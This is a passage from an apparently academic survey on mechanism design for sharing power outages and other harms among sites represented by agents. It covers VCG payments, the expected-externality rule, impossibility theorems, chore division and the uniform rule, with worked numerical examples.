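Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that a community with no information about the others will bid to make its worst outcome as good as possible. Suppose a site would lose c from an outage and gains nothing if another site goes dark. If it bids b, it loses c − b when it goes dark and pays b/(n − 1) when it doesn't. Its worst outcome is best when these are equal, which gives b = c(n − 1)/n and a loss of c/n either way. A, B and C would bid 6.7, 13.3 and 26.7 and lose 3.3, 6.7 and 13.3, the same as their expected losses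 in the lottery. The outage now goes to the right site, but the operator is left with a surplus of 13.3. An agent that knows the other bids can also do better by changing its own, so the auction isn't truthful.

Minehart and Neeman give up truthfulness to balance the budget. In their auction, the lowest bidder hosts and receives the second-lowest bid, which all the communities fund in proportion to the waste they produce. With equal shares and honest bids, B and C pay 6.7 each, and A receives 13.3 after covering its own share. No site does worse than it would expect to in the lottery.

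B's agent can gain by bidding 11 instead of 20, which cuts its payment to 3.7. But this is risky if the agent doesn't know A's loss, because if A bid 12, B would go dark, lose 20 and receive only 8. Minehart and Neeman argue that this risk keeps bids close to the truth, and prove that a community has little to gain from underbidding when there are many communities.

The table compares the rules for the same three sites. A minus sign means a loss, and each row sums to −10, the damage from the outage. Every row is based on honest reports except the low-bid row, which is based on the cautious bids above.

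| Rule | A | B | C | Operator | Is honesty best whatever the others report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG, sites pay to stay on | −10 | −10 | −10 | +20 | Yes |
| VCG, operator pays the dark site | +10 | 0 | 0 | −20 | Yes |
| Fair3 | −3.3 | −13.3 | −6.7 | +13.3 | Yes |
| BoundedFair1 | +3.3 | −3.3 | −3.3 | −6.7 | Yes |
| Low-bid auction | −3.3 | −6.7 | −13.3 | +13.3 | No |
| Minehart and Neeman's auction | +3.3 | −6.7 | −6.7 | 0 | No |

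Laboratory evidence counts against charging communities their own bids. Quah and Yong (2008), in *An assessment of four popular auction mechanisms*, compared first- and second-price siting auctions with and without penalty payments of the kind Kunreuther and Kleindorfer proposed. The penalties are supposed to restrain overbidding, but the auctions without them were better at minimising social costs, and truthful bids were more likely. This isn't very surprising, since even a cautious bidder in the low-bid auction would ask for 6.7 when its loss is 10.

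Untruthful bids can still lead to a good choice of site. Weiland (2008), in *Allocation, externalities, and the fair division approach*, ran an experiment on a related problem, in which a facility earns money for its host but harms the neighbours. None of the four rules tested made honesty optimal, and most bids were strategic, yet efficiency fell only slightly. One likely reason is that the ranking doesn't change if everyone distorts their figures in a similar way. Minehart and Neeman make this point about their own auction for the case where all communities' losses come from the same distribution, though they doubt that real communities are so alike.

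### A rule with balanced payments

An operator can have both balanced payments and the smallest total harm if it settles for Bayesian truthfulness. Kenneth Arrow published the solution in 1979, as did Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet. Under their *expected-externality* rule, each agent pays for the harm its report would cause the others on average, instead of the harm it actually causes. The payment depends only on the agent's own report, so the operator can pass the money to the other agents without distorting their incentives.

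Take two sites whose outage costs are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The site with the lower report goes dark. If agent i reports r and the other agent is honest, the other site goes dark with probability r, and its average cost when it does is r/2. The expected harm from i's report is therefore r²/2. Agent i pays this to the other agent and receives the corresponding amount in return. If the other agent reports s, agent i receives

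s²/2 − r²/2

on balance. The other agent receives the same amount with the opposite sign, so the payments sum to zero whatever the two agents report.

Now suppose agent i's true cost is c. Its site goes dark with probability 1 − r, and s²/2 averages 1/6. Its expected loss is

c(1 − r) + r²/2 − 1/6 = (r − c)²/2 + c − c²/2 − 1/6.

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it reaches its minimum of zero when r = c. Honesty is therefore best on average, and misreporting by d raises the agent's expected loss by d²/2. An agent with a cost of 0.4 expects to lose 0.153 if it is honest and 0.173 if it reports either 0.2 or 0.6. In the earlier example, where two sites named their prices, an outside fund had to pay 2/3 on average. This rule disconnects the same site without an outside fund.

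Like the Bayesian truthful rule in that example, it guarantees honesty only if neither agent learns the other's report in advance and the operator knows the agents' beliefs.

Minehart and Neeman object that rules of this type violate voluntary participation. In the two-site case, whether they do depends on the default. If the default is a coin toss, an agent with cost c expects to lose c/2 without the rule, and the rule leaves it better off by at least 1/24 whatever its cost. But if the other site goes dark by default, the agent loses nothing without the rule, so it will refuse the rule if its cost is above about 0.18.

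### Aircraft and household appliances

*Paying for Space* (Chakrabarti and Dixit, September 2026) applies VCG payments to autonomous aircraft that share a landing corridor. Operators differ in how much they care about fuel, control effort or leaving their preferred path, and an operator that exaggerates these costs can get a better route at the others' expense. In the proposed system, each operator reports its cost weights to a central planner, which gives every aircraft a moving region of airspace where it plans its own path. Each operator pays the cost that its aircraft's presence imposes on the others, or receives a credit if its presence helps them.

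The truthfulness proof requires the planner to find the outcome with the lowest total reported cost. That calculation is too hard here, so the planner uses a three-stage approximation, and truthfulness is no longer guaranteed. Chakrabarti and Dixit therefore call their system incentive-aware rather than strategyproof. They ran 70 simulations with three aircraft and compared honest reports with reports in which one operator multiplied its stated costs by 100. Lying left that operator better off by an average of 240,000 in the model's cost units without payments and worse off by an average of 2.74 million with them, although it still gained from lying in some runs. They tested only this one large lie, so the results are weak evidence about small exaggerations.

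Computing the payments is also slow, because the planner has to solve the problem again with each aircraft removed. Central planning took 147 seconds for three aircraft, 347 for four and 924 for five, which is too long for an aircraft on its landing approach.

A household may not know its costs well enough to report them. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, study a grid operator that wants homes to shift their heating or laundry. The operator asks each household which of two schedules it prefers, estimates its costs from K such answers, and bases VCG payments on the estimates. Landolt and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a household's gain from lying stays below a limit that shrinks roughly with 1/√K, so asking four times as many questions would about halve the limit. The proof assumes that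 costs depend in a simple way on known features of the schedules, and that mistakes in honest answers follow a particular pattern, becoming rarer as the gap between the two options grows.

### Poverty, harms without a price, and broken promises

All these rules measure a loss by the money that would make up for it, which favours those who have money. If C is a care home with only 5 to spend, it can't pay 10 to stay on, even though it has the most to lose. Paying the site that goes dark removes the charge, but Kunreuther and colleagues point out that poorer communities may ask for less compensation and may therefore end up with the facilities.

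They suggest a two-stage auction to protect such communities. Every community bids, and the agency draws one at random, publishes its bid and holds it to that figure. The others then bid again, and the lowest bidder hosts. Communities that don't host pay according to their first bids, so a poor one can bid almost nothing at first and raise its bid later if the agency draws someone else. But if the agency draws the poor community, that community hosts for almost no compensation. With three communities, this happens one time in three, so the auction protects poor communities little better than the plain lottery does. Chakrabarti and Dixit also mention adjusting an operator's future landing priority instead of charging money. The payments then wouldn't depend on wealth if all operators started with equal priority.

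Some people also refuse to put a price on certain harms. Kunreuther and Easterling (1996), in *The Role of Compensation in Siting Hazardous Facilities*, find that compensation can win public acceptance for landfills and prisons but has serious limits for facilities that people see as especially risky or illegitimate, such as nuclear waste repositories. The form of compensation can matter more than the amount. When a lawsuit blocked a coal plant on the Laramie River in Wyoming, environmentalists rejected $15 million because it looked like a bribe. They later accepted a $7.5 million trust fund to preserve bird habitat along the Platte River.

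In-kind compensation won't help if nothing can make up for the harm. An operator can instead exempt some sites before applying the rule, as Britain does with its protected sites, but then every site has a reason to claim the exemption. Even where money is acceptable, the amounts may seem unfair. *Hazardous Facility Siting When Cost Information is Private* concludes that payments that make honesty worthwhile often conflict with common views about how to compensate communities. Fair3, for example, charges B more than C.

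Another objection is that the chosen agent may take the money and not do its part. An operator can cut a site's power itself, but it can't make the site run a generator or process someone else's waste. Zhang and de Weerdt give an example in *Creating incentives to prevent intentional execution failures*. One agent has a goal worth 10 and spends 8 on the first step, and a second agent can complete the job at a cost of 1. VCG pays the second agent 2 in advance, so it earns 1 if it does the work and 2 if it doesn't.

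Their solution is to make payments only after the work is due. An agent that fails to do its part pays at least as much as it could have gained, and the rule compensates the agents that the failure hurt. Each agent then does best by reporting honestly and doing its part if the others are honest too, and no honest agent ends up worse off than if it had stayed out. Zhang and de Weerdt prove that when tasks depend on one another, no efficient rule can make honesty best whatever the others do, even if the operator detects every deliberate failure. The operator also can't tell a deliberate failure from an accident, so a site whose generator broke down would pay the same penalty as one that never tried to start its generator.

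## Properties that no rule can combine

VCG payments rarely balance, and the expected-externality rule balances them but may drive some agents away. A better formula won't fix these problems, because four theorems show that certain combinations of good properties are impossible. However, each theorem depends on premises that an operator can sometimes change.

### Truthful, efficient and balanced

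Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that, in general, no rule is dominant-strategy truthful, efficient and budget-balanced at once. An example with two sites shows why. Suppose their outage costs, c₁ and c₂, can take any value in a range that includes 1 and 2, and the site with the lower cost must take the outage.

As in Porter and his co-authors' proof, site 1's report can affect the amount it receives only by changing whether it goes dark. Site 1 must receive exactly c₂ more for going dark than for staying on. If the difference were smaller, a site 1 whose true cost was just below c₂ would exaggerate that cost so that it could stay on. If the difference were larger, a site 1 whose true cost was just above c₂ would understate it so that it could go dark.

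Site 1 therefore receives some amount f(c₂) if it goes dark and f(c₂) − c₂ if it stays on. Likewise, site 2 receives g(c₁) or g(c₁) − c₁. Since the site with the lower cost goes dark, the payments sum to zero only if

f(c₂) + g(c₁) = min(c₁, c₂)

for every pair of costs. If both costs are 1, the left side must be 1, and if both are 2, it must be 2. Adding these two equations gives f(1) + f(2) + g(1) + g(2) = 3. If one site's cost is 1 and the other's is 2, the left side must be 1 whichever site has the higher cost. Adding those two equations gives the same four terms, but now they come to 2. No choice of f and g can satisfy both.

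The argument requires costs that can vary gradually. Holmstrom (1979) showed that only rules in the VCG family are both efficient and dominant-strategy truthful whenever any set of preferences can change smoothly into any other.

The conflict remains when there are three sites. If each site's cost is either 1 or 2, there are eight possible combinations. Adding up the lowest cost in each combination gives 5 for the four combinations with an even number of 1s, and 4 for the other four. With balanced payments the two totals would have to be equal, because each adjustable term in the payments leaves out one site's report and so takes the same values in both groups.

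Some kinds of loss are exceptions, as Laffont and Maskin (1980) explain in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*. Suppose at least three sites share a cooling system and must agree on one temperature, and each site's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal. The efficient temperature is then the average of the ideals. Each term that the payments have to cancel involves at most two agents' reports, so the operator can assign it to a third agent without affecting anyone's incentives. Laffont and Maskin conjecture that this quadratic case is the only nontrivial one that allows balance. The exception doesn't apply when the harm is a single outage that one site must take whole.

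Designers usually give up exact balance. Apt and Conitzer search the VCG family for rules that never run a deficit and leave the agents as well off as possible. An operator could instead give up efficiency, as a rota does, or settle for Bayesian truthfulness.

### When one side bears the harm by default

Requiring only Bayesian truthfulness restores balance, but some agents may then expect to lose by taking part. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied one seller and one buyer whose valuations are private and independent. They showed that if each valuation can fall anywhere in its range and the two ranges overlap, no rule is Bayesian truthful, efficient and voluntary without an outside subsidy.

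An outage fits their model if agent 2 bears it by default. Agent 1 can sell relief by taking the outage, which costs agent 1 c₁, and the relief is worth c₂ to agent 2. The sale should go ahead whenever c₁ is lower than c₂.

Suppose each agent's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Under the expected-externality rule, an honest agent with cost c expects to lose c − c²/2 − 1/6. Agent 1 would lose nothing by default, but under the rule it expects to lose 1/3 if its cost is 1. It therefore needs a side payment of at least 1/3 to be willing to join at every possible cost. Agent 2 would lose c by default, so it expects to gain c²/2 + 1/6 from the rule. This gain is smallest, at 1/6, when its cost is 0, so 1/6 is the largest side payment it would be willing to make at every possible cost.

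The shortfall is 1/6, which is the subsidy that Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate for this case. The rule also saves 1/6, because the average harm falls from 1/2 when agent 2 always goes dark to 1/3 when the site that would be harmed less goes dark.

Perhaps a different efficient rule could do without the subsidy. To see why none can, write U(c) for the loss that an honest agent with cost c expects under any such rule. An agent that reports c′ goes dark with probability 1 − c′, because efficiency requires the lower-cost site to take the outage. If its true cost is c, it expects to lose

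U(c′) + (c − c′)(1 − c′).

Honesty is best only if this is never less than U(c). Comparing c with reports slightly above and below it shows that U must rise at a rate of exactly 1 − c, so

U(c) = U(0) + c − c²/2.

The operator can choose only the constant U(0), so every efficient and Bayesian truthful rule treats an agent the same on average as the expected-externality rule does, apart from a fixed side payment. The calculation above allowed for any side payment and therefore covers all of these rules. Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, proves the same result for group decisions such as how much pollution to allow.

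The revelation principle implies that bargaining can't avoid the problem either. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) applies the theorem to AI agents negotiating building retrofits, and concludes that the useful question is which property to relax and what would be lost by relaxing it.

Relaxing efficiency loses fairly little in the two-agent example. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the best voluntary rule without a subsidy moves the outage only if c₂ exceeds c₁ by at least 1/4. A simple bargaining game studied by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson reaches this limit. Both agents name a price, and if agent 2 offers at least what agent 1 asks, agent 2 pays agent 1 the average of the two to take the outage. In one equilibrium, agent 1 asks for 2c₁/3 + 1/4 and agent 2 offers 2c₂/3 + 1/12. If c₁ is 0.3 and c₂ is 0.5, agent 1 asks for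 0.45 and agent 2 offers about 0.42, so they miss a deal that would have saved 0.2. On average, the game still saves 9/64, about 84% of the 1/6 that an efficient rule would save.

The theorem can fail if there are gaps between the possible costs. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, recast as an outage, agent 1's cost is 1 or 4, agent 2's is 0 or 3, and each value is equally likely. The operator offers to move the outage from agent 2 to agent 1 if both agree, with agent 2 paying agent 1 a price of 2. They agree only when the costs are 1 and 3, the only case where the move reduces harm. Neither agent has a reason to lie or ends up worse off. But if there is even a small chance of every value in between, exact efficiency is again impossible.

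More agents can also help. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a rule that Preston McAfee published in 1992 for markets with many buyers and sellers. The operator works out which trades are efficient and, if necessary, cancels the least valuable one and uses that trade's bids to price the rest. The rule is dominant-strategy truthful, needs no subsidy, and loses at most one trade, from which the parties had little to gain.

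Another premise is that an extra dollar matters equally to an agent whatever else happens to that agent. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2014) drops this premise and assumes instead that people want the traded good more as they become richer. It finds that efficient trade is then possible if preferences don't respond too strongly to the private information. This assumption may suit households better than firms, since a richer household will probably pay more to keep its heating on.

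### Sharing the default

Suppose the two agents and their costs stay the same, but the default becomes a fair coin toss. An agent with cost c gains c²/2 − c/2 + 1/6 by joining the expected-externality rule. This gain is smallest at c = 1/2, where it equals the 1/24 given earlier. Every type therefore gains by joining, so the rule is voluntary as well as efficient, balanced and Bayesian truthful.

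An agent with a cost of 1/2 gains least because it expects to go dark half the time under the rule, just as it would under the coin toss. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, find the same pattern among partners who jointly own an asset and want to transfer it to whoever values it most. The partner who gains least expects to end up, on average, with the share it already has. A pure seller always wants to overstate its value and a pure buyer to understate it, but this partner is neither on balance, so it has no reason to misreport in either direction.

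The coin doesn't have to be fair. In the table, a negative number means some types need a side payment of that size before they will join. The agents can fund these payments themselves if the sum is at least zero. The figures are rounded.

| Chance that agent 2 bears the harm by default | Agent 1's smallest gain | Agent 2's smallest gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 70% | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
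| 79% | −0.14 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 90% | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| 100% | −0.33 | 0.17 | −0.17 |

The limit of about 79% matches the largest share that Cramton and his co-authors allow one of two partners when values are evenly spread. Without side payments, the limit falls to about 58%. They also prove that, for any number of partners whose values come independently from the same distribution, equal shares always permit an efficient, voluntary agreement and sole ownership never does, whatever the distribution.

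The results also apply to harms, and Cramton and his co-authors mention towns that need a shared hazardous-waste dump. For three sites with evenly spread costs, an equal lottery is well within the limit, and a default that gives B the outage 30% of the time and C 70% of the time is just within it.

An operator that assigns outages by lottery should also let the agents make a deal before it draws a site. After the draw, one site bears the whole harm by default, and the Myerson–Satterthwaite problem applies again. Cramton and his co-authors began with a similar case, a plan by the US Federal Communications Commission to allocate mobile phone licences by lottery. They argue that applicants would do better to bid among themselves before the draw than to trade afterwards, because the draw creates a sole owner.

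Neeman studies rights to pollute in a town with a factory. If the firm has the right to pollute, residents have to pay it to stop, so each understates the harm to make the neighbours pay instead. If each resident has the right to clean air, the firm has to compensate everyone, so residents overstate the harm. Neeman suggests an intermediate right, which lets the firm produce up to a certain level but requires the residents' agreement to produce more. A resident might then either pay or be compensated, so the incentives to understate and overstate the harm counteract each other.

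Such a right can make an efficient voluntary agreement possible, but the correct level depends on how much people are likely to suffer and what they believe about one another. Neeman points out that the level usually doesn't have to be exact, because when one level works, so do nearby levels. Where no level works, an arbitrator has to force some agents into the agreement, but little force is needed if the rights are well chosen.

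An equal split may not be enough if the agents' costs come from different distributions. For example, a care home and a warehouse may both know that an outage would probably hurt the care home more. *How to Dissolve a Partnership* (Moldovanu, 2002) surveys another complication, where one agent's private information affects what the outcome is worth to the others. This would happen if only A's agent had a good forecast of how long the outage would last. Differences in what the agents know then become a major obstacle, even if their initial shares are equal.

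### Large groups with a veto

Adding agents helps in a market because each trade needs the consent of only two of them, but it hurts when one decision binds everyone and anyone can block it. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that if all must agree and their valuations are independent, the chance of reaching an efficient "yes" falls to zero as the group grows. This happens even in one of their examples where everyone knows that "yes" is efficient.

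Suppose a plant would earn 0.6 per resident, and its pollution would harm each resident by either 0 or 1, with equal probability. In a large town, the average harm will be very close to 0.5, so the plant should almost certainly go ahead. But a resident who suffers no harm can claim a harm of 1, and this one claim will hardly affect the decision. The firm therefore has to pay unharmed residents nearly as much as harmed ones to keep them honest. That comes to about 1 per resident, and the firm has only 0.6.

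The premise that the residents' losses are independent is open to question. *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) assumes that the losses depend partly on a common fact, such as how toxic the emissions are. The mediator can then check each report against the others. In the paper's two-type version, the scheme that is best for the firm pays residents who claim harm only if everyone does. Unharmed residents think this is very unlikely in a large town, so they gain almost nothing by lying. As the town grows, the plant goes ahead whenever it should.

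This scheme never fines a resident, but it can leave the mediator with a very large bill. It also requires the budget to balance only on average. Even if the budget must balance in every case, Pesendorfer finds that the plant has a positive chance of going ahead in large towns, unlike when losses are independent.

### Choosing without payments

Suppose two agents share a building that must give up its heating, its lifts or its servers. They have to choose without using money, and each may rank the three plans in any order. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers every rule that picks one plan from such rankings without using chance. If the rule is strategy-proof and at least three plans can win, one agent is a dictator, meaning that its first choice always wins. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Satterthwaite (1974), in *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions*,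 proved the theorem independently.

*Strategyproof Mechanisms* proves the case of two agents and three outcomes by going through all 36 pairs of rankings. A shorter version also works. Call the three plans X, Y and Z, write rankings in the form X > Y > Z, and suppose the rule is strategy-proof.

1. Suppose the rule picks X, and one agent then changes its ranking without moving X below any plan it used to beat. The rule must still pick X. If it switched to Y, the agent would gain by lying either before the change (if it preferred Y then) or after it (if it didn't).
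2. If both agents rank X first, the rule picks X. Some pair of rankings leads to X, and by step 1 the agents can move X to the top and reorder the rest without changing the result. The same is true of Y and Z.
3. Let agent 1 report X > Y > Z and agent 2 report Y > X > Z. The rule can't pick Z, because agent 2 could then get X by ranking it first. Suppose it picks X. (If it picks Y, swap the agents' roles.)
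4. Let agent 2 change its report to Y > Z > X. The rule can't switch to Y, or agent 2 would have gained by making this report in step 3. It can't switch to Z either, because agent 1 could then get Y by ranking it first. So X wins although agent 2 ranks it last, and by step 1 agent 1 gets X whenever it ranks X first.
5. Let agent 1 report Y > X > Z and agent 2 report Z > Y > X. The rule can't pick Z, because agent 1 can secure X, and it can't pick X, because agent 2 could then get Y by ranking it first. So it picks Y. By step 1, it still picks Y if agent 1 reports Y > Z > X. Repeating step 4 shows that agent 1 gets Y whenever it ranks Y first, and the same reasoning then gives it Z.

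The theorem applies only when there are at least three plans. With two, a majority vote is strategy-proof, because an agent that votes against its favourite can only help the other plan. The theorem also assumes that agents might hold any ranking of the plans. If everyone knows that site A's agent cares only about whether A goes dark, many rankings can't occur and the theorem doesn't apply. Payments, such as those in VCG, can also avoid the theorem by ruling out some rankings, because every agent then prefers more money to less.

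Adding chance to the rule helps only a little. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) proved that any strategy-proof rule based on strict rankings is a random mixture of rules that depend on a single agent's ranking and rules that allow only two outcomes. For example, an operator could draw one ballot at random and carry out its first choice, or draw two plans at random and hold a majority vote between them. If there are at least three plans and the rule must never pick one that every agent ranks below the same alternative, the rule must choose a dictator at random. This is fairer than a permanent dictator, but it ignores how strongly agents prefer one plan to another.

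### Which premises hold for AI agents

Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that agents decide whether to take part after learning their own costs. An owner that uses an AI agent could commit earlier. In the example where agent 2 bears the harm by default, before either agent learns its cost, agent 1 expects to lose 1/6 under the expected-externality rule and agent 2 expects to gain 1/3. If agent 2 pays agent 1 a fixed 1/4, each owner expects to gain 1/12, and the conflict disappears. However, once agent 1 learns that its cost is 1, it expects to lose 1/12 and will want to leave. The owners therefore need agents that they can't withdraw or reprogram before the next outage. This solution fails if an owner knows in advance that its costs are always high, as a hospital might.

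Shared beliefs are a more doubtful premise. The figures of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/24 depend on both agents and the operator considering every cost from 0 to 1 equally likely. Tian doesn't assume that AI agents share beliefs with one another or with the designer. If they don't, an operator can't calculate the right expected payments from its own beliefs, and the agents may judge the same offer differently. The conflict that Green and Laffont found would remain, because it doesn't depend on beliefs.

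Independence is also unlikely where agents protect similar businesses from the same storm. This lack of independence may help the operator, since it can compare their reports as in Pesendorfer's model. All the calculations with payments also rely on losses and payments adding up. That may not hold if an agent has a fixed budget, because the money left in it may matter more after a large payment.

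The theorems also assume that agents will lie when they gain by it. If both agents were honest even when lying would benefit them, the operator could ask for their costs, move the outage whenever that reduced the harm, and set the price halfway between the two reported costs. With costs of 0.3 and 0.5, agent 2 would pay 0.4 and each side would gain 0.1. But *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) finds that truthfulness depends on the model, and each agent's owner chooses its model. If agent 1's owner switched to a model that reported 0.49, the price would rise to 0.495 and agent 1's gain would nearly double.

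## Dividing harm without payments

Some groups can't or won't use money. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Distributional Information* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) gives the examples of an organisation sharing out its computers and a food bank distributing donations. US airlines have shunned cash markets for landing slots. One objection, according to *Assignment of Arrival Slots* (Schummer and Vohra, 2013), is that such markets would price out smaller flights and so hurt small communities.

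### One harm, one chance

Suppose one site must go dark, nobody pays, nobody can check the reports, and each agent cares only about its own site's chance of going dark. Whether an agent would lose 10 or 40, it minimizes its expected loss by getting the lowest chance it can. If a report of 40 led to a lower chance than a report of 10, an agent with a loss of 10 would report 40, and in the reverse case an agent with a loss of 40 would report 10. A dominant-strategy truthful rule must therefore give both reports the same chance, whatever the other agents report. The same goes for any other pair of reports, so an agent's chance of bearing the harm can't depend on its own report.

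With two sites, this leaves only a fixed lottery. Site 1's chance can depend only on site 2's report. But site 2's chance is whatever remains, and it can't depend on site 2's report, so neither report has any effect.

With three sites, A's report could still move the outage between B and C. For example, the operator might disconnect B if A reports less than 30, and C otherwise. A's agent has no reason to lie, but A's loss doesn't show whether B or C would lose more. If the sites' losses are independent, each site's loss is independent of its chance of being disconnected. The expected total harm is then the sum of each site's average loss times its average chance of being disconnected, and a lottery with those fixed chances would do equally well. The operator's best truthful rule is therefore to always disconnect the site it already expects to lose least. If it expects the same loss at every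 site, no truthful rule does better than a lottery or a rota.

Requiring only Bayesian truthfulness doesn't help, because an agent's average chance still can't depend on its report. The earlier rule that checked whether A and B reported above or below 30 used the reports, but if the two losses are independent, it produces the same expected harm as a coin toss.

Every type ranks the outcomes the same way, so no choice among them can separate a site that would lose 10 from one that would lose 40. This obstacle differs from the one Gibbard and Satterthwaite found, which arises when agents might rank the outcomes in any order. To learn anything, the operator has to offer choices on which different types disagree.

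### Several harms at once

Suppose an operator must assign a morning outage and an evening outage to two sites, one to each. Site 1 would lose 10 in the morning and 30 in the evening, and site 2 the reverse. The operator asks each site's agent which outage would harm its site less. If the answers differ, each site gets the outage its agent named. If they match, the operator tosses a coin to assign the outages.

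Honesty is now a dominant strategy. If site 2's agent names the evening and site 1's agent is honest, site 1 gets the morning outage and loses 10. If site 1's agent lies, a coin toss decides, and site 1's expected loss is 20. If site 2's agent names the morning, honesty leads to the coin toss and the same expected loss of 20, while with a lie site 1 gets the evening outage and loses 30.

The operator learns which outage harms each site less, but not which site would suffer more overall. If site 2's losses were 300 and 100, the total loss would be lowest, at 40, if site 1 took both outages. The rule would still give site 2 the evening outage, for a total loss of 110. Multiplying all of a site's losses by ten doesn't change which outage harms it less, so its agent would make the same choices.

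In *When is Truthfully Allocating Chores no Harder than Goods?*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2025) remove this overall scale by setting each agent's total harm to 1. They study two agents dividing chores that can be split, such as hours of outage. They prove that if a rule treats both agents alike and its result changes smoothly with their reports, it is truthful only if it is *swap-dictatorial*. Under such a rule, a fair coin toss decides which agent chooses its favourite bundle from a fixed menu, and the other agent takes the rest. Because the chores can be split, the agents can take the average of the two possible results instead of tossing a coin. The rule for the morning and evening outages is also swap-dictatorial, with a menu of two bundles.

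Such rules can cause far more total harm than necessary. Li and colleagues define the *efficiency ratio* as the lowest possible total harm divided by the total harm under the rule, in the worst case. They prove that it is zero for every smooth, truthful rule for two agents, so no such rule can guarantee a total within any fixed multiple of the minimum. With goods, an equal split always achieves at least half the best total. Suppose each agent assigns 0.01 to one item and 0.99 to the other, and they disagree about which item gets 0.99. An equal split totals 1 whether the items are goods or chores, but the best possible total is 1.98 for goods and 0.02 for chores.

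The proof supposes that some rule does guarantee a fixed multiple, and derives a contradiction in four steps:

1. Take a large number of chores. Each agent finds half of them nasty and half mild, and one agent's nasty chores are the other's mild ones. To keep the total cost low, an agent choosing from the menu must take clearly more of its mild chores than of its nasty ones.
2. Now make half of the chores costless to both agents and divide the rest into nasty and mild in the same way. The menu can treat all chores alike, so the agent could choose its old bundle with the items rearranged, so that it takes only a small share of the chores that still matter.
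3. The agent will choose a different bundle only if that costs it no more. But the new bundle must again contain clearly more mild chores than nasty ones, so the share of nasty chores has to fall by at least a fixed amount.
4. After enough rounds of halving, that share would have to be negative, which is impossible.

The argument needs many chores, so it doesn't rule out good results for small problems. With the two outages, the total is at most twice the minimum if each site's losses add up to the same figure.

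Fairness is easier to achieve. Li and colleagues take a truthful rule for sharing goods and apply it to the agents' costs, which tends to give each agent the chores it minds most. They then split each agent's bundle equally among the other agents. The resulting rule is also truthful, and if the original gave each of the n agents at least an equal share by its own valuation, the new one gives no agent more than 1/n of its total cost.

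Chores that can't be split are harder to share fairly. A common standard is the *maximin share*, the burden an agent would bear if it divided the chores as evenly as it could into one bundle per agent and then received the worst bundle. *Strategyproof and Approximately Maxmin Fair Share Allocation of Chores* (Aziz, Li and Wu, 2019) describes a method in which agents choose one after another, each taking a preset number of chores. An agent can't change its turn or its number, so it does best to take the chores it minds least. Agents who choose early have more mild chores available and generally take more of them. With suitable numbers, no agent's burden exceeds its maximin share by more than a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of chores per agent.

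No truthful rule that doesn't use chance can be perfectly fair. Aziz and colleagues prove that any such rule must sometimes give an agent at least 4/3 of its maximin share. Li and colleagues raise this lower bound to 3/2 for two agents with four chores, and the bound approaches 2 as the number of chores grows.

Extra information or simpler preferences can help. If everyone already knows how each agent ranks the chores, as when every site finds evening outages worse than night ones, Aziz and colleagues show that taking turns is truthful and gives no agent a burden of more than twice its maximin share. If each chore harms an agent by one of only two amounts, such as 10 or 40, Li and colleagues construct a lottery in which honesty gives each agent its best expected outcome. No other division would make one agent better off in expectation without hurting another. Before the draw, no agent would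 prefer another's prospects, and after it, dropping a single chore would remove any envy.

### When agents want part of the burden

Sometimes an agent wants some of the burden, but not too much. Suppose the three sites must share 12 hours without power over a month. Site A has six hours of maintenance that it can do only with the power off, B has two and C has one. These hours are each site's ideal share, and a site's loss grows as its share moves away from its ideal in either direction.

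Dividing the hours in proportion to the stated ideals would give A eight hours. A's agent could report an ideal of three instead and get exactly six. The *uniform rule* removes this incentive to misreport. If there are more hours than the sites want, the operator sets a minimum and gives each site its ideal or the minimum, whichever is larger. If there are fewer, the operator sets a maximum and gives each site its ideal or the maximum, whichever is smaller. The operator chooses the minimum or maximum so that the shares add up to the total hours available. Here it is three hours in both cases.

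| Site | Ideal hours | Share of 12 hours | Share of 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 1 |

C's agent would like fewer than three of the 12 hours, but any report of three or less gives C the same share, and a higher report gives it more. A already gets its ideal share. Yves Sprumont proved in 1991 that this is the only rule that is strategy-proof, treats agents alike and leaves no way to help one agent without hurting another.

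If all three sites wanted zero hours, each would get four, the same as under a rota. The uniform rule also ignores how much harm each extra hour does. C gets three hours even if an extra hour harms it ten times as much as it harms B.

Autonomous vehicles at an intersection also have ideals of this kind. *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments* (Sayin, Lin and colleagues, 2018) considers two vehicles that each want to cross at a certain time. An intersection manager lets the vehicle with the earlier reported time go first. Both must cross exactly when told, so claiming to be ready now is risky, but each still has a reason to report an earlier time than it wants. For example, if both want to cross at second 20, crossing takes eight seconds, and the manager leaves a one-second gap, then both report second 16 in equilibrium. One crosses at second 16 and the other at second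 25.

Sayin and colleagues propose asking each vehicle for its earliest possible time and its desired time. Their rule then enters reports for the vehicles, choosing the equilibrium closest to the best outcome for both. They call the rule strategy-proof, citing the revelation principle. But the equilibrium depends on both vehicles' times, so a lie by one vehicle also changes the report entered for the other. The standard proof of the revelation principle doesn't cover this case, because in the original mechanism a vehicle can change only its own report.

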